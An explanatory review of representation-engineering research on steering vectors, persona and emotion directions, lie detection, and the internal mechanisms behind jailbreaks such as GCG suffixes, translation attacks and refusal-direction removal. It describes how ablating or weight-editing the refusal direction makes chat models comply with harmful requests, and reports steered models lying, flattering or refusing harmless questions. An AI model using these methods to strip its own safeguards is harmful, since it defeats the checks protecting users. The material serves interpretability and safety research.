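*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out a different limitation of plain addition. Because the method adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present, the coefficient alone doesn't determine how the model ends up behaving. In the example, adding 5v raises the gloomy average to 6.6, which is normal cheerfulness, but raises the cheerful average to 11.6, far outside anything in the data.

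### Reading vectors, contrast vectors and LoRRA

Zou and colleagues tested three sources for the vector. The simplest is the reading vector itself, which is the same for every input.

A contrast vector is computed separately for each input. The researchers run the same question through the model with two opposite prompts, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then add the difference to the model's activations as it processes the original question. Because changing one layer alters all the layers after it, they work from the earliest chosen layer to the latest, editing each before computing the contrast for the next. This takes more than three times the usual computation for every reply.

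Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) avoids that cost by training the change into the weights. For each training question $x$, the original model produces activations for the plain question and for the two prompted versions, $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$. The target at layer $l$ is

$$r_l^{\text{target}} = h_l(x) + \alpha\,\big[h_l(x^{+}) - h_l(x^{-})\big] + \beta v_l.$$

Training then adjusts the model to bring its activations at the reply positions, when given the plain question, as close as possible to this target. In the honesty experiments, $\alpha$ was 5 and $\beta$ was 0, so the target did not include the reading vector, and the model learned to reproduce the effect of a contrast vector.

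"Low-rank" refers to how LoRRA stores the change. A full update to a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. LoRRA builds the update by multiplying a 4,096-by-8 matrix by an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together contain 65,536 numbers. The original weights stay frozen during training, and afterwards the researchers can merge the update into them, so the model runs at normal speed. Training took 40 to 80 steps, with 16 examples per step.

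### Honesty in Llama 2

A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model's statements match its beliefs. A model can therefore be honest and wrong. It can also give a false answer while representing the correct one internally, which Zou and colleagues call dishonesty. Checking answers against the facts cannot distinguish honest mistakes from dishonesty, but reading the model's internal activity might.

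They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its multiple-choice version, MC1, the standard method is to count the model as choosing whichever answer it gives the highest probability. The researchers compared this with two alternatives. One was to ask the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The other was LAT, with a truthfulness direction from one of three small sets of examples, none of which came from the test questions. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

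| Llama-2-Chat model | Standard scoring | Asking for a rating | LAT, three example sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0 to 58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9 to 69.8 |

The 70B model did worst under standard scoring and best with LAT. The researchers concluded that larger models represent the truth more accurately internally, and that the low standard scores are largely due to models giving answers that conflict with what they internally represent as true.

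The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. Standard scoring measures which answer is the most likely text, and a popular misconception can be very likely text. It also multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which tends to penalize longer answers. A model could score badly for these reasons without lying. For the 70B model, asking it to rate answers recovers 29 of the 40 points between standard scoring and the best LAT result, so prompting alone could achieve most of LAT's improvement. LAT added the most for the 7B model, which was bad at rating answers.

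LAT also did better on average than ordinary prompting with worked examples across five question-answering benchmarks. The gain was about 11 points on both OpenbookQA and RACE, but less than one point on CommonsenseQA. Occasionally a run did much worse than average because its examples happened to share a superficial feature, which PCA picked up instead.

To find a direction for honest behaviour, the researchers paired statements with instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The resulting direction distinguished the two in over 90% of new examples. They then built a lie detector by adding up the scores from 20 middle layers at every token, and tested it on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, a model without refusal training. In one scenario, a student who got a D− has destroyed the teacher's gradebook and must report the grade. The model wrote that it would admit to the D−. When the researchers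 added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the detector responded more strongly.

But the detector also responded to a phrase about a grade being so high that it "would raise suspicion", although the model was discussing a lie rather than telling one. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless replies. These directions therefore respond at least partly to the topic.

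Steering gives stronger evidence that a direction affects how the model works, because it changes the model's behaviour. The researchers went back to TruthfulQA and steered Llama 2 towards honesty, this time using standard scoring throughout. They took the vectors from general instructions unrelated to the test. Activation Addition, in the third column, is an earlier method that gets its vector from a single pair of prompts.

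| Model | No steering | Activation Addition | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 38.8% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

Steering raised the model's score, which telling it to be more truthful had not done. The contrast vector took the 13B model from 35.9% to 54.0%, about as high as LAT had scored by reading the same model. LoRRA achieved roughly two-thirds of that gain with almost no extra computation per reply. The plain reading vector raised the score much less, probably because one fixed vector can't suit every question.

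### Power, immorality and other concepts

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of text-based games that measures how many points a model earns, how much power it seeks, and how much harm it does. Zou and colleagues used LoRRA to steer Llama 2 against power-seeking and immorality, and averaged the results over 30 games. The 7B model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its game reward was almost unchanged (19.5 to 19.4). The 13B model improved by similar amounts, and its reward rose slightly.

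These are reductions of 4% to 7%, so the steered models still behaved much as before. Steering the other way raised the 7B model's immorality score to 110.0 but hardly affected the 13B model. The result shows that a change learned from ordinary instructions can carry over to a long series of decisions, but not that such a change makes a badly behaved agent safe.

The paper also applies the same tools to many other concepts, mostly in less depth. One test asked Llama-2-Chat-13B to describe a typical patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The model described a woman 97% of the time and a black woman 60%. Subtracting a direction for racial bias reduced these rates to 55% and 13%. The direction came from examples about race, so its effect on gender suggests that the model's representations of different kinds of bias partly overlap.

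### From contrast pairs to persona vectors

Activation Addition showed in 2023 that subtracting one prompt's activations from another's could produce a usable steering vector. But a single pair of prompts also differs in irrelevant ways, which adds noise to the vector. Later that year, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* reduced this noise by averaging the difference over hundreds of pairs, and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. This difference-of-means method became a standard way to steer open models.

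In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the extraction of vectors for personality traits, which they called persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a researcher supplies only the name of a trait and a description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". Another language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both prompts, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations over the two sets of replies. Adding more of the sycophancy vector moves the model's replies from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery.

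Persona vectors have uses besides steering. The score at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply, so a developer could spot a problem before the model writes anything. Developers can also score training examples to find ones likely to shift a model's personality. To help prevent fine-tuning from instilling an unwanted trait, they can add that trait's vector during training and remove it afterward. The vector supplies the shift that the training data would otherwise cause, so the weights don't need to change to produce it.

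Much of the work since then has tested how predictably a model's behavior changes when researchers scale or combine these vectors. In *PERSONA* (2026), researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the measured trait rose almost exactly in proportion to the vector's coefficient for nine of the ten. Vectors also combined as expected, with the sum of "inventive" and "outgoing" raising both openness and extraversion. But *PERSONA* also found that traits such as "dependable", which the model's training had already encouraged, had little room to rise.

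*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. The paper tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and scored replies from 0 to 100 for each trait. A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. It counted as steerable if it started lower and rose by at least 10, and as intractable if it started low and stayed there or if the procedure couldn't produce a vector. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural and one intractable. Gpt-oss-20b had 18, 29 and five, leaving out "evil", for which the model refused to write the examples needed to make a vector.

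All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering had the largest effects on traits that training discourages, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, partly because the scale is capped and a trait that starts at 90 can't rise by more than 10. The scores came from gpt-oss-20b, so it graded its own replies in half of the study, although it gave similar trends to GPT-4.1-mini in a check on three traits. More persuasively, a psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked which of 17 traits are desirable in a clinician, and the models' defaults matched on 16 of them.

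Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Sometimes two steerable traits interfered so badly that the model showed neither. This never happened when the model showed one of the two traits by default.

A prompt can override a steering vector. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found directions for the Big Five personality traits that worked well for detecting personality, but when a prompt explicitly described a personality, the model followed the prompt instead of the steering vector.

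### Where character directions come from

Researchers need a model with public checkpoints to test whether safety training creates a trait direction or the direction exists beforehand. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B to look for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A half-trained model doesn't follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue the text.

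Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but before that point the model couldn't write coherently enough to provide examples. The humour vector appeared much later than the evil vector and had only a small effect even at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction. This is well above the similarity of two random directions in thousands of dimensions, which would be close to 0.

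Fine-tuning on sample replies did little to weaken the evil and sycophantic directions. Most of the reduction came from the next stage, which trained the model on comparisons between better and worse replies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in a second open model, Apertus-8B. Their results suggest that training a chat model mostly strengthens or weakens existing traits.

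In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and collected 1,200 replies for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the averages. In all three models, the first principal component, the direction along which the roles differed most, ran from professional roles such as reviewer and analyst to figures such as bards, tricksters and ghosts. The model's ordinary assistant character was close to the professional end.

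The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to fully adopt the identity of a role. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

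Models also moved away from the assistant end of the axis without any steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near that end when users asked for help with code or writing, but moved away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious. The further a model had moved after one turn, the more likely it was to give a harmful reply on the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since "demon" gave more harmful replies than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

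To hold a model in place, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping. With $v$ as a direction of length 1 and $\tau$ as the lowest acceptable score, the rule is

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

The rule changes an activation only when its score is below $\tau$, adding just enough of $v$ to raise the score to $\tau$. In the earlier example, the activation (5, 0) had a score of 3, so a threshold of 4 would move it to (5.6, 0.8) and leave cheerful sentences unchanged. This avoids the main weakness of plain addition, which shifts every activation by the same amount. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%.

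The three models in this study were much larger than those typically used in research, but none reasoned before answering. Qwen can do this, but the researchers turned the feature off.

### Emotion directions

Zou and colleagues found directions for six emotions in Llama-2-Chat-13B, using over 1,200 short scenarios such as finding a worm in an apple. The model originally complied with none of the 500 AdvBench instructions, but it complied with all of them when they added the happiness direction. Adding the sadness direction had no effect. Their sample reply is an excited ramble, so complying didn't necessarily mean giving a useful answer. Still, the result shows that a direction with no obvious link to safety can affect refusals.

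The most detailed emotion study since then was done on a closed model by researchers at the company that has its weights. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed directions that also varied in neutral text.

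The researchers then asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, and used its choices to rate each activity the way chess players are rated from their games. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had best predicted Claude's preferences also changed them most (a correlation of 0.85). The researchers stress that none of this implies that Claude feels anything.

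Work on open models has found similar directions in much smaller systems. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) still uses a version of the 2023 method, with PCA on contrasting examples and steering in the middle third of the layers. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked as intended in all nine models it tested, the smallest being GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Its main measure was the rise in the target emotion's activation, which is weaker evidence than a change in the text. The rises ranged from 16 to 7,591 for similar steering strengths, mostly because the models' activations differ in geometry. The raw numbers therefore can't be used to compare how emotional two models are.

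*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used three human raters to check whether steering a model along a line between joy and anger changed the tone of its text. The raters, who didn't know which way the model had been steered, all agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. Text steered towards joy stayed fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity, which might have counted as a success on a test that measured only emotional tone.

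Any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output, so researchers need to show that the particular direction matters. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which studies directions for positive and negative feeling, uses random directions as controls in some of its experiments. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares its emotion directions in Qwen models with fifty random ones, and keeps each added vector to between 1% and 5% of the size of the original activation. It also tests removing the emotion directions against removing random ones, with the two changes scaled to the same size, and counts only the accuracy lost beyond what the random removal causes.

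## What happens inside a model when an adversarial suffix works?

When an adversarial suffix gets a chat model to comply with a harmful request, the model may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and complied anyway. For GCG suffixes, most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Researchers can still measure a difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, which is all "recognise" means here, but the signal that normally leads to a refusal is weak or missing.

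### The harmfulness reading on Vicuna-13B

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" (2023) tested this in Vicuna-13B. The paper used 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 64 harmless ones from real chat conversations to find a direction in the model's activations that separated the two kinds. This direction classified over 90% of new instructions correctly.

Vicuna refused 99% of harmful instructions without an attack. It refused 65% when the prompt included a handwritten instruction to start the reply with "Sure, here's", and only 16% when the prompt included a universal GCG suffix. But the harmfulness reading still classified over 90% of instructions correctly under both attacks.

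This result alone is less conclusive than it seems, because harmful and harmless instructions could remain distinguishable even if the harmfulness signal had become much weaker. The direction may also partly track the topic, since the words of the request are still in the prompt.

A steering test on the same model is more convincing. It used the conditional method, which pushes each activation further towards whichever side it is already on. If the suffix had made the model represent harmful requests as harmless, the steering should have made compliance even more likely. Instead, refusals under the suffix attack rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless instructions that the model followed fell from 98% to 92%.

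### The refusal direction

A year later, Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal itself. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens between the user's text and the reply. For each layer and template position, they took the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens would give 160 candidate directions. They picked the best one using another 32 instructions of each kind. A good candidate had to stop refusals when they removed it, cause refusals when they added it, and otherwise change the model's behaviour as little as possible.

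They did this for all 13 of their chat models, then ran two tests on each. First, they removed the direction at every layer and token position while the model processed 100 harmful instructions. The models had refused nearly all of these before, but now they refused far fewer and wrote unsafe replies. Second, they added the direction at one layer while the model processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models started refusing those. When asked for three ways that yoga benefits physical health, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga could be dangerous.

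The paper concludes that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, but one of its results suggests that Llama 2 can also refuse without it. The paper also made the removal permanent through a mathematically equivalent edit to the weights, and tested the edited models on HarmBench. The edited Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of requests with its default system prompt and 62.9% without it. For Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference.

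Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect but left open what it represents. The two sets of instructions differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them, so the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### The suffix experiment on Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues studied how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They found a suffix that stops the model from refusing, then took 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses and ran each one three times: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix was a control, since adding any tokens changes the activations somewhat.

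At the last token before the reply, the activations had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction whether the instructions were unchanged or had a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the similarity dropped to about the level for 128 harmless instructions.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head draws on earlier tokens in its own pattern and adds its output to the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, the dot product of a head's output with the refusal direction measures how much that head directly contributes to the direction. The researchers picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. These heads normally attend to the request, but with the adversarial suffix much of their attention moved to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell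 steeply.

This analysis is weak evidence for a general theory. It covers one suffix on the smallest of the 13 models, and the researchers call it preliminary. They also didn't restore the heads' attention to the request to see whether the model would refuse again.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

With a suffix attached, harmful requests still looked harmful inside Vicuna but looked like harmless ones inside Qwen. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) offers a way to reconcile these seemingly contradictory findings by proposing that a model represents harmfulness and refusal as two signals at different tokens.

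They first deleted the chat template tokens that follow the user's instruction. The refusal rate on harmful AdvBench instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B, from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B, and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2-7B. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on what the model computes at these tokens, which the user doesn't type.

The researchers compared the model's activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so they looked at cases where the model refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these cases mostly resembled those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the end of the template, they resembled those for other requests that the model had handled the same way, by refusing or accepting.

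A difference of means at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

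To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the allowed answers. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as expected if it makes the request seem harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally did not change the answer, as expected if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

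They also took prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model and checked how many the harmfulness reading still classified as harmful:

| Model | GCG suffix | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

The suffixes nearly always left the harmfulness reading intact, as in the Vicuna test. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the template tokens, where refusal is the stronger signal, so their result is consistent with this. Persuasive rewording, by contrast, often makes the model represent a request as harmless.

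The design of a transformer partly explains the difference. Attention never draws on later tokens, so a suffix cannot change the activations over the request before it, only those from the suffix onward. A persuasive rewording replaces the request itself, so it can change the activations there too.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B also varied in their internal effects, although they did not include GCG. A prompt that gave the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. PAIR, an automated rewriting attack, suppressed the harmfulness direction and left the refusal direction active, yet the model still complied. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction alone determines whether a model refuses.

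For the persona and rewriting attacks, the harmfulness signal was strong again within the first 32 tokens of the reply. So even a model that had failed to detect the harm in the prompt detected it while writing the answer, but too late to switch to a refusal. Chua and colleagues also found that the separation between the two signals depends on the layer. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers, so an intervention in the middle of the model could affect both.

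The separation also appears in gpt-oss, a more recent kind of model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a direction in gpt-oss that clearly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal reading.

Translation can defeat refusal either by weakening the model's internal signal that a request is harmful or by leaving that signal intact but unable to trigger a refusal. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three open models of seven or eight billion parameters in 18 languages. In languages such as Turkish and Hindi, a probe could still pick out harmful requests under conditions where the models often complied. The harm signal was present but didn't move the activations far enough along the refusal direction. Writing a language in a different script weakened refusal more, because the harm signal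 itself collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 15% of harmful requests in ordinary Hindi and 99% when the Hindi was in Latin letters. These rates count any reply that isn't a refusal, so some of the replies may have been useless.

For GCG suffixes, *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured which concept directions changed most at the last token before the reply. The suffixes moved the activations towards concepts the researchers had labelled "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure", among others. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher. The labels are interpretations, but a shift towards producing harmful content would be hard to explain if the suffix had simply made the request look innocent.

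### The path from the suffix to the template tokens

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* includes the causal test that the Qwen experiment lacked. The researchers combined their 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B with 741 harmful instructions, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. Only some of these worked as jailbreaks, so the researchers could compare them with the ones that failed.

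In the first experiment, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the attention that carries information from the suffix to later parts of the text, one part at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the path to the template tokens, but blocking the path to the opening words of the reply only occasionally made an attack fail.

A suffix's effect through this path evidently goes beyond making the reply begin with "Sure", even though GCG searches only for suffixes that make a certain opening likely. The researchers tested this by writing an agreeable opening into the reply themselves. For most suffixes, blocking the path to the template tokens still made more than 60% of the attacks fail.

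The next experiment did the reverse. The researchers made 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases the failed attack then succeeded, even though its prompt still contained the failed suffix. Also copying the outputs at the first few reply tokens helped only slightly more.

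To measure how much a suffix takes over at the end of the prompt, they defined a dominance score. Let $y$ be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and let $y_T$ be the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$. The score is

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all the groups add up to 1. Suppose the total output is (3, 4), with (3, 3) coming from the suffix and (0, 1) from the request. The suffix scores (3 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.84, and the request scores 4 / 25 = 0.16. The researchers call it hijacking when one part of the prompt has a much higher score than the rest.

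GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of suffix tested, which included random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. The request's contribution shrank correspondingly. In one example, it began to fade after layer 7, before the suffix became dominant after layer 15.

Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes are more universal than others. Across 350 suffixes, a suffix's average dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of instructions it worked on, which is moderate and leaves much of the variation unexplained. The relationship held even when the researchers measured dominance only in attacks that ended in a refusal, so it isn't just a side effect of the attack succeeding.

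They then changed GCG's objective so that the search also rewarded attention from the template tokens to the suffix. Each search still used only one request. The share of instructions on which the average suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% for Gemma2-2B, from 2.1% to 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and only from 35.1% to 38.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) had earlier looked for an attention effect in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, which studied universal triggers, the forerunners of GCG suffixes. They found no conclusive evidence that DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier, gave the triggers disproportionate attention. They suggested instead that a trigger acts like a single point in the space of meanings, close to the kind of text it is meant to produce, and found some support for this in GPT-2. The two accounts don't necessarily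 conflict, because DistilBERT and GPT-2 had no refusal training to overcome and no chat template for a trigger to take over.

The attention study measures how much the suffix contributes at the template tokens, but it doesn't establish what that contribution consists of. The suffix might simply draw attention away from the request, so that the heads that contribute to the refusal direction receive little input from it. The suffix might also add something that actively favours compliance.

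Crowding out can happen without adversarial text. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared open-ended questions about hazardous subjects with multiple-choice versions of them. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open-ended form, the cosine similarity between the model's activations and its refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. In the multiple-choice version it was less than 0.04, close to the level for harmless questions. The cause was the instruction to answer with a letter. When the researchers disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to picking a letter, the probability of a token that typically begins a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. The increase is small, so these heads can be only part of the explanation, but it is what one would expect if choosing a letter competes with refusing.

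### One refusal direction or many?

Much of this evidence relies on a single refusal direction, and later researchers have disputed whether there is only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages, starting from a random vector and adjusting it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. They also penalised any vector whose removal changed the replies to harmless requests.

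The directions they found controlled refusal about as well as the difference-of-means direction, or better, with fewer side effects. Removing the difference-of-means direction lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA, and using the new direction instead reduced that loss by 40% on average. This suggests that the difference-of-means direction captured something besides refusal.

They went on to look for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Given $N$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, the region they searched for is a cone:

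$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative, because reversing one of the directions would work against refusal. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest sampled direction became less effective as dimensions were added, though the decline was smaller in larger models.

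Perpendicular directions can be part of the same mechanism. When the researchers removed one, the model's activations in later layers often contained less of the other. They therefore set a stricter standard, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close enough to this standard to count, though each was less effective than those found before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together prevented refusal more often than removing the difference-of-means direction.

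A gradient search might find directions that control refusal but play no part in the model's normal operation. To test whether an input could affect one of these directions, the researchers ran GCG with an extra term that rewarded suppressing it. The resulting suffixes suppressed the direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But because the search rewarded suppressing that direction, the result doesn't show that ordinary suffixes work by suppressing it. The directions may also have more in common than the independence test suggests, because the researchers optimised them all towards the same sample replies, which they had generated using the original refusal direction.

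In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others covered requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities, or treated the model as a person. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

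However, adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more of the requests it should refuse, but also more of the requests it should answer. In Gemma, at the strength reported, all 11 directions produced refusal rates of at least 92% on requests it should refuse and 93% on requests it should answer. Differences between directions would be hard to see at rates so close to 100%, but the researchers describe the same trade-off at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the direction for professional advice produced disclaimers.

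Removing the directions gave a different picture. This table shows the percentage of refusals that turned into some other kind of reply:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 categories | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Most effective category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Direction from a mix of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A direction based on one kind of refusal usually had little effect on the others, but a direction based on a mixture affected most of them. The different kinds do seem to share a component, which a narrow set of examples captures badly. However, Joad and colleagues also report that removing a general safety direction eliminated most refusals of unsafe requests, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% score for the same direction on Gemma in the broader test.

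They found further evidence of a shared component by using sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Gemma and Llama into features. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger set was specific to particular topics or styles. Steering with the average of ten refusal features again raised both kinds of refusal together, while random features had a much weaker effect. Two refusal directions can therefore point different ways and still share many features.

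The sharpest disagreement with Arditi and colleagues comes from *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which studies an attack that writes the first words of the model's reply for it. The researchers looked for a direction that separates refusing from complying when the harmfulness of the request is held fixed. The one they found was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction (a cosine similarity of 0.06), but it predicted the model's decision poorly. It scored 0.648 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, only slightly better than the harmfulness direction's 0.640. No single direction, layer or attention head they tested removed refusal selectively. Arditi and colleagues had compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so some of their direction's effect may come from harmfulness.

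With a broad enough set of examples, researchers can usually find one vector that makes a model refuse more or less. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a transformer's refusal direction can be rotated into the activation space of Falcon-Mamba, a model with no attention, and control refusal there too. But a model may also refuse through mechanisms that this vector doesn't control. Arditi and colleagues measured a drop in the refusal direction's activation in Qwen 1.8B, which is good evidence that their suffix suppressed refusal. However, an attack can also succeed while the direction stays active, as PAIR did on Llama-3.1-8B.

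## How far can readings of internal representations be trusted?

A reading can show that a model's activations contain information related to a concept. Researchers need further tests to show that the model uses that information, and they still have no reliable way to establish what a model believes or intends. These limits affect the evidence on adversarial suffixes, where a high harmfulness score was a main reason for thinking the model had recognised the harm.

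### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues sort the evidence for a direction into four kinds:

| Kind | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Scores new examples and checks the predictions | The activations contain information that goes with the concept |
| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the direction and compares the model's behaviour with normal | Activity along the direction affects behaviour |
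| Termination | Removes the direction and measures what gets worse | The model needs the direction for the task |
| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then restores only the direction | The direction is enough for the task |

Termination resembles a lesion study in neuroscience, and recovery a rescue experiment in genetics, in which researchers disable a gene and then put it back.

Correlational evidence is the easiest to misread, because a classifier can separate its two sets of examples by any difference between them, including length or subject. Manipulating a representation gives causal evidence, but it doesn't identify a unique direction. Joad and colleagues added directions for 11 kinds of refusal, some of them nearly perpendicular to each other, and refusals rose by almost the same amount each time.

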